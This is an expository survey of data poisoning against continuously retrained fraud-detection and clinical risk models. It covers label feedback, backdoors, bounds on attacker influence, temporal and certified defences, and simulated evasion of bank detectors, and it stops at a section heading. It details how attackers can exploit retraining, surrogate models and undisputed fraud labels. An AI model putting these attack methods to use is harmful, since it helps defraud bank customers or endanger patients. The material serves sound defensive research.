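# Data poisoning of continuously learning fraud-detection and clinical decision systems

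## How fraud and clinical models keep learning, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training samples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Attackers have repeated chances to do this under continuous learning, in which an operator updates a deployed model with newly collected data. Banks retrain the models that score payments for fraud, and some hospitals update the tools that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, readmission or death. The new records form the model's training stream, and anyone who can add a record to that stream has some influence, though often tiny, over the next version.

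### The update cycle in a bank

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe the cycle in the system their industrial partner uses for card payments. When a customer pays, the terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the spending limit. Hand-written blocking rules then refuse plainly fraudulent requests, and the rest go through. The system next compares each authorised payment with the cardholder's history (average spending, the number of purchases that day, the place of the last one), and a classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) uses these aggregated features to estimate the probability of fraud. The highest-scoring payments raise alerts. Investigators call the cardholder, mark the payment as genuine or fraudulent, and block the card if they find fraud. They usually check the card's other recent payments too, so one alert can produce verdicts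 on several payments.

Each verdict becomes a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to reproduce. Label feedback is the process that turns outcomes into labels, and in card fraud, investigators can label only a small share of transactions. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) worked with the payment company Worldline and set the investigators' capacity at 100 alerts a day. Their test stream contained 12 million transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Cardholders supply further labels when they dispute payments they did not make. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that the bank labels the remaining payments as genuine by default once a set number of days has passed without a dispute, and adds them to the training set. It then retrains the classifier, usually once, at the end of the day.

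The waiting period exists because fraud comes to light slowly. On one real system, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the operator had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most blocks came within a week to ten days. Banks would like to learn about new schemes sooner, so Carcillo and colleagues train one classifier on investigators' recent verdicts and another on older payments whose labels have settled. They then take a weighted average of the two scores. They also examine labeling a selection of unchecked payments as genuine straight away, which will seldom be wrong because fraud is so rare.

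*Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) lists three sources of labels for online shops: chargebacks, which arrive late; manual reviews, which take minutes to a few hours; and the system's own rejections, which are almost immediate. It warns that the rejections may be unreliable. A model that learns from them is trained on its own guesses as if they were confirmed fraud, and the shop rarely finds out whether a rejected customer was honest. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) uses the term "endogenous censoring" for cases where the model's decision to reject keeps the true outcome out of the data.

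### The update cycle in a hospital

In a hospital, software computes a risk score from the patient's record and shows it to a clinician. The clinician decides whether to treat the patient, and staff later record and code what happened. If the developer refits the model, the new training data may include that record.

A model's score can change the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in septic patients within six hours. Clinicians who see a high score give fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the record shows a patient with alarming signs and no event, and a model retrained on many such records will learn that the signs were harmless. In the paper's other example, a prediction of death can help bring about the death. A hospital offers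 ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted survival is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for a stem-cell transplant recipient with severe lung failure, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining, the model predicts 0% for such patients.

Both cases are hypothetical, but the problem has a mathematical basis. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, model what happens when a developer naively refits a score that already drives treatment. The new score is miscalibrated, meaning its stated risks no longer match the true ones, and performance can worsen even as the fitting procedure improves. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* raises the same concern about live systems, that updates may remove useful signals from a tool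 because the tool worked. A clinical model can therefore deteriorate after an update without any tampering, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence of poisoning.

Clinical labels also arrive more slowly. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives a delay of days or weeks for card fraud and months or years for some clinical settings. Most clinical models may not be learning at all. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 prognostic models that had reached clinical use and found that developers had updated only seven (13%). Four of those updates were recalibrations, which adjust a model's stated risks to fit new data. The review's search covered only published work and ended in January 2024, so hospitals may be updating more models than it found. Still, the review found no common clinical equivalent to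 the daily retraining of a bank classifier.

### Why operators update, and how

Operators update their models because of concept drift, a genuine change over time in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Customers change how they shop, and fraudsters drop schemes that banks have learned to catch. In medicine, patient populations and clinical practice shift, so a model fitted to last year's patients gradually becomes less accurate. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes a "learning prediction system" that feeds monitoring results back into the model in real time.

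A model's update policy is the rule for when to retrain it and on which data. Some operators retrain on a schedule. Others retrain when a drift detector, a type of statistical test, signals a change in performance. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* notes that such detectors compute their statistics only from cases whose labels have arrived, which excludes payments or patients that nobody has checked.

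Under the fastest policy, the model adjusts its parameters after every labelled sample, so a bad sample takes effect before anyone can inspect it. Retraining at intervals, as banks do each night, leaves time for inspection, but a bad sample can influence every new version for as long as it stays in the training set.

Developers often fine-tune language models on user feedback, adjusting a trained model with ratings or corrections from the people who use it. An example would be a hospital assistant that drafts notes and learns from doctors' edits. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that attackers could manipulate such feedback to shift a model's behaviour gradually, without breaking into the developer's systems.

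A locked model, by contrast, keeps the same parameters until its maker releases a new version. The glossary of the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, distinguishes locked models from continual-learning models, which have a defined process for changing their behaviour and so may give a different output for the same input after an update. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA wrote that the AI software it had cleared or approved until then was typically locked. It now has guidance on planning for later changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Locking a model prevents new records from changing its behaviour between releases, but it lets drift accumulate and does not undo poison in the original training data.

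### Poisoning, evasion and the main types of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that an already trained model misclassifies. A thief might do this by keeping each transfer close to what the account holder normally spends. Poisoning instead changes the model itself, so its effects can last, as *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, points out.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a widely cited vocabulary for these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which separates poisoning by aim. Targeted poisoning changes decisions on chosen cases. For example, a fraud ring might want a bank's detector to pass large transfers from a few particular accounts and behave normally otherwise. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers accuracy in general. Fraudsters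 might submit many payments that look like ordinary purchases and let the bank catch them, until the retrained detector blocks so many honest customers that the bank has to switch it off.

Attackers can pursue these aims in several ways. In label flipping, they give training samples the wrong label. A dishonest clerk, for example, could code sepsis cases as uneventful stays. Clean-label poisoning alters a sample's features but leaves a label that looks correct. Someone might add faint noise to correctly diagnosed skin photographs so that the next model misreads one patient's lesion. A reviewer who compares each picture with its diagnosis will find nothing wrong. A backdoor is a planted rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer only when a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. For example, a fraud detector might learn to approve any transfer that carries a particular payment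 reference.

These attacks affect measured accuracy very differently. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and, separately, 8,000 of clothing. When 20% of the digits had random wrong labels, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.1% to 83.0%, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. They also planted a backdoor triggered by a small white square in the corner of the image. It worked on 96.7% to 100% of test images with the square across both datasets, and accuracy on clean digits never fell by more than 1.2 points. The training sets were fixed, so the experiment did not test how long a backdoor survives repeated updates, but it shows that an operator who checks only overall accuracy can miss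 one.

Poisoning research began in computer security. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues generated fake network traffic to mislead Polygraph, a system that writes signatures of computer worms. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues trained spam filters on spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail, which made the filters reject legitimate mail. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, credit Barreno and colleagues with introducing poisoning attacks. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, by treating poisoning as an optimisation problem of finding the training points that most increase the model's error. Backdoors followed in 2017 with BadNets, an attack on image classifiers. The March 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev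 and colleagues is still the edition that NIST lists as final.

### Describing the attacker

Researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal includes whether the poisoning is targeted or indiscriminate, and in fraud the attacker's goal is nearly always money.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the target model, a grey-box attacker knows something, and a black-box attacker knows nothing. In a bank, relevant knowledge also includes facts that have little to do with the model's internals, such as the victims' past payments and the update policy. An attacker who knows that the bank retrains its model nightly can time the next step accordingly. Grey-box and black-box attackers can train a surrogate model to imitate the target and test samples on it first. This often works because different models trained on similar tasks tend to make overlapping mistakes.

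An attacker's capability is what they can control. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control over training samples, their labels, later inputs, the model's parameters and its source code. A thief with access to a customer's account chooses the amount, time and number of payments, but the bank computes the aggregated features and assigns the labels. The thief therefore has to find a sequence of real payments that produces the desired features. A member of hospital staff who codes diagnoses has more control over labels than over the patient's measurements. A backdoor attack requires someone to plant a trigger in the training data and present it again later, which a fraudster can do fairly easily if they can send payments both before and after a retraining.

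### How one evasion can poison the next model

Suppose a thief sends a payment from a stolen account on day *t*, designed to get a low risk score from the classifier. Investigators check only the *k* riskiest payments, and this one is not among them. If the cardholder does not dispute it within the waiting period of *δ* days, the bank adds it to the training set on day *t* + *δ* with the label "genuine". The payment has then evaded the current classifier and poisoned the training data for the next one, and the thief never needed access to that data. Paladini, Monti and colleagues based the simulated attacks in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* on this combination of evasion and poisoning. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, also describes how fraudulent transactions made to look benign can skew the decision boundaries of models that detect fraud and money laundering.

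Such a payment does not fit neatly into the standard categories. It meets NIST's condition for clean-label poisoning, because the attacker does not control the label, but the label is false, as in label flipping. Because the bank itself applies the false label, an audit for unauthorised label changes would find none.

The chain often breaks because cardholders read their statements and dispute payments they didn't make. A dispute labels the payment correctly as fraud, which helps the bank catch the next one. Most of the frauds in the 2022 measurements came to light within ten days, well inside a waiting period of, for example, a month. But delay statistics cover only frauds that somebody eventually found, and the ones that matter for poisoning are those nobody reported. The shortcut of immediately labelling unchecked payments as genuine removes even the protection of the waiting period. At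 a fraud rate of 0.2%, a random batch of 1,000 payments contains about two frauds, so nearly all the labels are right on average, but this is less reassuring if an attacker has chosen which frauds go undetected.

The same chain could occur in a clinical system. If a tool rates a sick patient as low-risk, the clinician might order fewer tests, the disease might go unrecorded, and the record would then enter the next training set as a healthy case. An attacker who could lower the risk score would therefore also cause the false label.

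Some specialists doubt that poisoning is practical against banks. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that outsiders generally cannot reach the training set. They add that a production system handles so many transactions each day that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough to affect training. They therefore concentrate on evasion. Their objection deserves weight, partly because two of them, Olivier Caelen and Gianluca Bontempi, also co-wrote the account of how undisputed payments enter the training set. It is most convincing against indiscriminate poisoning, where the attacker has to shift the model's behaviour for millions of customers.

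It is weaker against targeted poisoning. The thief needs to change decisions on only a few accounts, and the classifier scores each payment partly by comparing it with that account's history. Several undetected frauds become part of that history and make the next one look more normal, even if the bank never retrains the model. Poisoning experiments therefore have to separate this effect from a real change in the model. The number of samples needed to change the model depends on the update policy, especially how much weight it gives to recent records.

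## Mathematical analysis: how far bad samples can move a model that learns from a stream

A running average is about the simplest model that learns from a stream, and an attack on it can be worked out on paper. Suppose a bank keeps an estimate θ of the typical payment and corrects it after every new payment z:

θ(t+1) = (1 − η)θ(t) + ηz(t)

The learning rate η, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest payment. At η = 0.01, the new estimate is 99% old estimate and 1% new payment. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model through small corrections, follows this rule when used to estimate a mean.

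Suppose honest payments average μ and an attacker supplies a share ε of all payments, each worth z_adv. The average incoming payment is then (1 − ε)μ + εz_adv = μ + ε(z_adv − μ). Apart from random fluctuation, the estimate settles at this average, so the attacker shifts it by ε(z_adv − μ) in the long run.

The learning rate η affects how fast the estimate shifts, but not its expected final shift. If the estimate starts at μ, the expected shift after t payments is ε(z_adv − μ)(1 − (1 − η)^t), which reaches about 63% of its final value after 1/η payments and 95% after 3/η.

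Suppose honest payments average €100 and the attacker makes 2% of all payments, each of €2,000. The long-run estimate is 100 + 0.02 × 1,900 = €138. With η = 0.01, the expected estimate is about €124 after 100 payments and €136 after 300. If the attacker stops, the estimate falls back at the same pace. With η = 0.001, the rise and fall take ten times as long, but the long-run estimate under attack is still €138. Slower learning therefore gives the bank more time to notice the attack. To make the final shift smaller, the bank has to reduce the attacker's share or limit how extreme a sample can be. For example, if no honest payment exceeds €500, capping recorded amounts at €500 would lower the final estimate to €108.

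### A small share of all data, a large share of one history

Lunghi and colleagues are doubtful about poisoning mainly because no ordinary thief can make 2% of a large bank's payments. Five transfers of €2,000 among a million others raise the bank-wide average payment by about one cent.

The thief's share is much larger in the account's own history, which the classifier also uses. If the customer made ten honest transfers and the thief adds five, the thief has supplied a third of it. With the same amounts as before, the account's average rises from €100 to €733, so a transfer of €2,000 goes from twenty times the average to less than three times. This shift happens without retraining. If the bank also fits a separate profile or model to each customer, the thief has supplied a third of its training data.

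A sudden €2,000 transfer would probably raise an alert, so a careful thief would start with smaller amounts and increase them. How fast the thief can raise them depends on what the detector accepts as normal and how quickly old transactions lose their influence on it.

### Moving the boundary step by step

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far bad samples can move a detector that raises an alarm for any point farther than a radius r from the centre of its training data. The detector adds accepted points to its training data and recomputes the centre. An attacker who wants it to accept a distant point can send a sample just inside the boundary, on the side facing that point. The centre and boundary then shift slightly towards the sample, so the next sample can lie a little farther out. Kloft and Laskov proved that the attacker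 does best by placing every sample exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the target.

If the detector keeps all its data, each new sample counts for less than the one before. Starting from n training points, i attack samples can move the detector's centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. With 1,000 training points, moving it three radii takes at least 1,000 × (e³ − 1), or about 19,100, attack samples. The number of attack samples needed grows exponentially with the distance, as Nelson and Joseph found in 2006.

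A detector that never forgets is slow to follow concept drift, so operators usually limit its memory. With a fixed window of n points, each attack sample moves the centre by r/n, so i samples move it i/n radii. When n is 1,000, the same three-radius move takes 3,000 samples. Kloft and Laskov considered discarding the oldest point, a random point, or the point nearest to the new sample. Under none of these rules did the number of samples needed grow exponentially with the distance, as it does when the detector never forgets, although the evidence for the nearest-point rule comes from simulations.

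These figures assume that the attacker sends all the new data. When honest samples arrive as well, they pull the centre back. The running-average formula gives the balance point. Let D be the long-run shift in radii. The attacker's sample always lies one radius beyond the current centre, so it is D + 1 radii from the honest mean, and therefore D = ε(D + 1). Solving for D gives

D = ε/(1 − ε)

Kloft and Laskov proved this limit for the expected shift, and it holds however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii. An attacker with a third of the traffic, like the thief in the customer's account, can move it by at most half a radius. To move it a full radius, an attacker needs half the traffic.

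The formula also assumes that the detector keeps accepting every honest sample. In practice, a shifted detector starts to reject some, which weakens the pull back towards the true centre. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed an operator who stops updating and restores a safe earlier version once the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. The bound on the expected shift then becomes (ε + α(1 − ε))/((1 − ε)(1 − α)). For a 5% attacker and a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, the bound is still only about 0.054 radii.

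Both limits hold only if the distribution of honest data stays the same. If customers change their habits, false alarms can rise without an attack, and the restored version may be out of date.

Kloft and Laskov also ran the attack on recorded web traffic, using exploits from 20 classes and a detector trained on 250 requests. An attacker who controlled all the new data never had to send more samples than 35% of the size of the training set to get an exploit accepted. So the attacker's share of the traffic matters far more than the number of samples.

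### Planning an attack as a control problem

The attacker can repeat one simple move against the centre-and-radius detector, but the best next sample against most other models depends on the model's current parameters and on the samples still to come. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats choosing these samples as a control problem, like steering a vehicle.

At each step the attacker sees the current model θ(t) and the next honest sample z(t), and replaces the sample with a(t). The model then updates to θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), a(t)), where f is its learning rule. The attacker tries to minimise the expected sum of λg_nef(θ) + g_per(z, a) over all future steps, discounted by a factor γ per step. Here g_nef measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, g_per measures how much the attacker altered the sample, and λ sets the balance between them.

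The attacker does not know which samples will come next but can estimate their distribution from those already seen. Zhang and colleagues' attacker simulates likely future samples, plans a sequence of alterations, carries out only the first, and then plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control and use it in cars and chemical plants.

In a toy example, a clustering model was learning the centres of two groups of numbers, at −1 and +1. It started from −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push it out to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps the total cost to the attacker was:

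| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy: minimises the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Planner: looks 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Attacker who knows the whole future stream | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker made small alterations whose combined effect stayed small. The planner made large alterations early on to drive the model to its target, then needed only small ones to hold it there. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in ten tasks built from real datasets. Greedy attacks did little better than no attack, while planned attacks did as well as attacks with full foresight in all seven tasks where the planner could look 80 steps ahead.

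They also proved a bound on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the true distribution. The loss is at most γC_max·d/(1 − γ)², where C_max is the largest possible cost of one step and d is the total difference between the estimated and the true distribution. For data drawn from a finite set, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples observed. The bound is loose, and at the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, it is uninformative until d falls to about 0.01. The measurements are more worrying than the theorem because the planner in the toy example lost less than 1% compared with full foresight.

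### What the order of the stream is worth

A year earlier, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, measured how much an attacker gains by exploiting the order in which samples arrive. Their attacker knows the entire stream in advance and may alter a limited number of its 400 examples. They compared this attacker with one who prepared poison using a method for fixed training sets and inserted it at random positions, and with one who only flipped labels. Attacks that exploited the order did more damage than either alternative on images of digits and clothing and on spam data, but not on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset. These results come from experiments on linear classifiers, and no theorem supports them.

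The best time to attack depended on the learning rate. When only the final classifier mattered and the rate was constant or fell slowly, the attacks concentrated on the end of the stream. When the rate fell quickly, they concentrated on the beginning, because later samples could hardly change the model. Models with a quickly falling rate were also the easiest to damage.

When every version of the classifier mattered, as it does for a fraud detector in daily use, the most effective attack overall was to alter a block of early samples and then reinforce the effect at regular intervals. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging many successive classifiers so that no version depends heavily on a few samples, but they did not test this.

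### When accuracy collapses

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) gives exact formulas for attacks that alter labels. A "teacher" function produces correct labels, and a "student" model learns from them. The attacker moves each label part of the way from its correct value to the value given by a different target function. Larger changes carry a larger penalty, and the parameter C sets its strength.

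For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the optimal attack leaves it a fraction 1/(C + 1) of the way from the correct function to the target. If the target is the exact opposite of the correct function, a student that has moved less than halfway produces smaller outputs with the right sign, so its classification accuracy stays at 100%. When C falls below 1, the student passes halfway, every sign is wrong, and accuracy drops to zero. An operator who monitors only accuracy would get no warning before it drops.

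The drop is more gradual with smaller batches. Margiotta and colleagues found a similar collapse in experiments with four image classifiers, from logistic regression to large pretrained networks.

Small batches also help the attacker. At C = 1, a greedy attacker moves the student 75% of the way to the target when the student learns from one sample at a time, about 55% with batches of ten, and 50% with very large batches. In this calculation, the attacker applies one setting to each batch, and a single setting fits one sample better than it fits many. An attacker who can tune each label separately keeps the full advantage at any batch size.

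An attacker who reaches only a share ρ of each batch has less influence. In large batches, the effect is the same as raising C to C/ρ. At C = 1 and ρ = 2%, the student moves only about 2% of the way to the target. To move it more than halfway, the attacker would have to push the poisoned labels about 25 times as far as the target value. That is conceivable for numerical labels, but not for a bank's labels, which can only be "fraud" or "genuine". The sudden collapse is therefore a danger mainly where attackers control a large share of the labels.

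Margiotta and colleagues found that greedy attacks did nearly as well as attacks with full foresight. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but the two groups define "greedy" differently. Margiotta's greedy attacker considers the effect on the next model and tunes how much weight to give it, which partly substitutes for planning. One group's attacks also alter labels, while the other's alter features.

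In all three studies, the attacker has more power than a thief defrauding a bank. The attackers alter other people's samples or labels, and most know the model's parameters at every step. A thief can only add payments and learns about the model mainly from which payments go through.

### A limit on attackers who adapt

A certificate is a proved upper bound on the damage that any attacker within stated limits can do. An attack experiment can't establish such a bound, because a cleverer attacker might do more damage. Most certificates assume that the attacker prepares all the poison before training starts. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) derived a certificate for an attacker who watches the model throughout and chooses each sample accordingly. They assume that each incoming sample has a fixed probability ε of being the attacker's and that poisoned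 samples stay within a permitted range.

Let ℓ(θ) be the damage when the model is in state θ, and choose any function λ that assigns a number to every state. The theorem states that the attacker's long-run average damage cannot exceed the largest possible value of

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

where θ′ is the next state, E is the expected value, and the maximum runs over all states and all permitted poisoned samples. Over a long run, the increases and decreases in λ cancel out, so the average of the whole expression equals the average damage. An average can't be larger than the maximum. Adapting does not help the attacker get round this, because the maximum already includes every state the model could be in and every sample the attacker could pick.

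To apply the theorem to the running average, let u be the error of the estimate, let v be the distance of a poisoned sample from the true mean, and measure damage as u². Choose λ = u²/η. For a small learning rate, the expression is 2εuv − u², plus terms that vanish as η shrinks. Its maximum over u is (εv)², at u = εv. If poisoned samples can lie at most €1,900 from the mean and make up 2% of the stream, the bound is 38², the square of the €38 shift in the first example. An attacker who watches the model can therefore do almost no more damage here than one who sends the same extreme payment every time.

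For more complicated models, it is hard to find a λ that gives a useful bound. Bose and colleagues restrict λ to quadratic functions, which lets them compute certificates for estimating a mean and for training linear classifiers. They tested the classifier certificates on image data and on ratings of language-model answers. On the images, with 1% to 5% of samples poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than the certified bound.

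The method does not yet cover deep networks, and as it stands it does not fit the decision trees common in fraud detection. The certificate bounds only the average damage over an indefinitely long run, so a short attack can temporarily do more harm than the bound. It also assumes that honest data comes from one unchanging distribution, which the operator must know or approximate from similar tasks. The operator must also estimate ε, which could be 0.0005% for a whole bank and 33% for one customer.

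### Limiting the attack by time

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit an attack by its timing instead of by ε. They point out that attackers can often create as many samples as they like, for instance by opening more accounts, but cannot backdate them. They describe an attack by its earliness (how long before the end of data collection it began) and its duration (the time from the first poisoned sample to the last). Within given limits on both, the attacker may insert or remove any number of samples.

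One defence trains a separate classifier on each period, such as a month, and lets the most recent k classifiers vote. An attack that began τ periods ago can have affected only the last τ classifiers. If 24 monthly classifiers vote and the attack began eight months ago, the 16 oldest are certainly clean. If 13 of those choose one answer and three choose another, the attack cannot change the result, because the second answer would get at most 11 votes even with all eight suspect classifiers behind it. Even if all the clean classifiers agree, the result is no longer guaranteed once the attack has lasted about half the voting window.

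Wang and Feizi tested the method on classifiers that sorted 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 monthly classifiers, a sizeable share of the predictions was provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Safety is harder to prove for a given duration because the attack may fall anywhere in the window. The task was difficult, and the undefended model was right only 54% of the time.

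The method adds little training computation, since the operator fits one new classifier per period and reuses the old ones. But the old classifiers keep voting on new cases. In a bank, classifiers trained on up to two years of outdated fraud patterns could outvote those trained on the months in which a new scheme appeared.

Through label feedback, frauds that a poisoned model misses can keep entering the training set as genuine payments after the attacker has stopped. The guarantee holds only if the bank counts those later records as part of the attack.

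### When poisoning looks like genuine change

All the guarantees so far need some restriction on the attacker. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask which restrictions are enough. They study a model that learns from a sequence of T tasks, each with its own batch of data. After each batch, the new parameters w(t) minimise

average loss on the new batch + ½‖w − w(t−1)‖²

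where the distance in the second term is weighted by a matrix H(t). This is regularization-based learning: the penalty keeps the model close to its previous version. A large H(t) makes it change slowly, and an infinite one makes it ignore the batch.

Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways:

- **Frequency.** A frequent attack poisons a fixed proportion of tasks. An infrequent attack poisons a fixed number, however long the stream runs.
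- **Size.** Each attack has a budget M, which limits the expected squared size of the alterations. The attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- **Direction.** A shifted attack pushes the data in some direction on average. A non-shifted attack adds noise that averages to zero.

By this definition, an attacker who poisons one nightly batch in a hundred, indefinitely, is frequent.

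The question is then whether the model's error goes to zero as the number of tasks grows:

| Frequency | Size | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Error goes to zero with a task-to-task check |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Error goes to zero, faster with a specially chosen penalty |

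The proof of the negative results uses a single parameter, for which the update is again a running average. Let c(t) be the weight on the old model, so that 1 − c(t) is the learning rate, and let the attacker add the same amount Δ to the label in every task. After T tasks, the expected error is

Δ + c(1)c(2)…c(T) × (initial error − Δ)

The model ends up with some error whatever penalty is chosen. If the product of the weights shrinks to zero, the initial error disappears, but the model ends up wrong by Δ. Otherwise, the initial error never fully disappears, even without an attack.

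For unbounded noise, the reason is that averaging T noisy values reduces the variance by a factor of T at best. If the variance of the attacker's noise grows as fast as T, the variance of the average doesn't shrink as T increases.

The result for shifted attacks reflects a limit on any method that learns only from the stream, with or without a penalty term. Suppose customers spend €100 per payment on average and an attacker adds €38 to every recorded payment. The bank receives the same data as it would if customers had really started spending €38 more. The method must produce the same model in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. Hu and Duan describe such poisoning as statistically indistinguishable from legitimate change. To tell the two cases apart, the bank needs information from outside the stream, such as calls to customers or a trustworthy record of where the data came from.

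The theorem shows only that bad cases exist, and the attacker in its proof poisons every task, so it doesn't establish that an attacker who reaches 2% of the data can defeat every defence. In the first example, the 2% of payments at €2,000 would stand out clearly in a plot of the amounts, even though their effect on the average looks like ordinary inflation. An attacker is hardest to detect when the poisoned data as a whole resemble data that honest customers might produce, which usually takes either many samples or small changes.

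### The task-to-task check

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose a check on successive updates. A large change to the model can come from a poisoned batch or from a clean batch that corrects damage done by earlier poison, so rejecting every batch that causes a large change could discard clean data.

Their solution combines the last two updates so that the older history cancels out. In the one-parameter case with a constant weight c, a little algebra gives

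[w(t) − w(t−1)] − c[w(t−1) − w(t−2)] = (1 − c)[y(t) − y(t−1)]

where y(t) is the value the latest batch points to. Whatever happened before the last two batches has dropped out. What remains is a direct comparison between them. With many parameters, Hu and Duan use matrices to do the same for the features that both batches have in common.

The operator calculates the size of this difference after each task and compares it with the recent average. If the difference is unusually large, one of the last two batches is suspect. The operator cannot tell which one from the size alone, so they discard both updates and return to w(t−2).

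With a suitable threshold, the remaining error is of order K²/(pT), where K is the number of poisoned tasks and p is the accepted probability of any false alarm on honest batches. The error goes to zero as T grows, but possibly slowly. For ten poisoned batches and p = 5%, the expression equals 2,000/T. Ignoring constant factors, a bank that updates nightly would need more than 2,000 batches, or over five years, to bring it below one.

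Hu and Duan tested the check on two image datasets, each split into 100 tasks. They poisoned ten tasks at random, and the check flagged all of the attacks.

Under the one-parameter formula, an attacker can get past the check by adding the same amount to every batch from the start, because successive batches then agree and the score stays low. A shift that grows slowly enough also keeps the score low. An abrupt but genuine change, such as a new payment product or a public holiday, can make the operator throw away two clean updates.

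When an attacker frequently adds bounded noise that averages to zero, rejecting the affected batches would leave the model almost nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan instead choose the penalty to protect the parameters that the attacker can disturb most. They prove that this speeds up convergence in a special case where the set of protected parameters stays the same.

The proofs of both defences assume a linear model, one true set of parameters shared by all tasks, and an attacker who alters only labels. They therefore leave out the genuine drift that makes banks update their models. The theory also excludes replay methods, which store old samples and train on them again. A bank's nightly retraining on a window of past transactions is closer to replay than to the penalty method.

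Hu and Duan included one replay method, iCaRL, in their experiments. It withstood infrequent attacks better than a standard penalty method did, because its stored clean samples counteracted the poison, but it did worse than the penalty method when attacks were frequent. That comparison used image data whose labels arrived with each batch. In a bank, labels arrive late and depend partly on the model's own alerts. Researchers have so far studied this feedback loop through simulation.

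## Simulated attacks on bank and payment fraud detectors

The attackers in the mathematical studies choose feature values or labels directly, which a thief who has taken over someone's online banking cannot do. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) examines what such a thief can control and whether it is enough to evade the bank's fraud detection.

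### What a thief controls

Carminati and colleagues conclude that a thief can freely choose a transfer's amount and time, but not its recipient or internet connection. The recipient has to be someone who will pass the money on, usually a "money mule", and the connection depends on how the thief got into the account. The thief can also decide how many transfers to make.

The thief can't easily use the attack algorithms that researchers developed for image classifiers, because the bank computes most of its classifier's features from the customer's history. Those algorithms adjust the features a little at a time until the model's output changes, and they may produce values that no real series of payments could have, such as total payments of €300 over the past day but only €200 over the past month.

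Lunghi and colleagues add some practical obstacles for attackers. Some features depend on information outsiders can't see, such as the number of recent frauds at a payment terminal. Testing the live system risks losing stolen cards, which cost money. A successful payment also doesn't mean the fraud has escaped detection, because an investigator may still block the card later.

Carminati and colleagues work around the feature problem by trial and error. Their attacker has an old set of bank transfers and trains a surrogate model on it. For each victim, the attacker drafts possible transfers, computes their features from the victim's history, and submits only those that the surrogate accepts. The researchers tested this attack on six detectors, using about 471,000 real transfers from a large banking group. They trained the detectors on data from October to January and attacked them in February,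 without retraining them. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers, roughly the number that the bank's staff could inspect.

An attacker who knew nothing about the detector, but had the old dataset and a month of each victim's history, got 54% to 100% of the submitted frauds past it. Logistic regression missed nearly all of them, and a random forest missed 60% to 63%. Banksealer, a system the bank was using, missed 75% to 95%. These detectors did not learn from the attack, so the attacker succeeded through evasion rather than poisoning, perhaps helped by the effect of the earlier frauds on the victims' spending profiles.

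### The same attack on a detector that retrains

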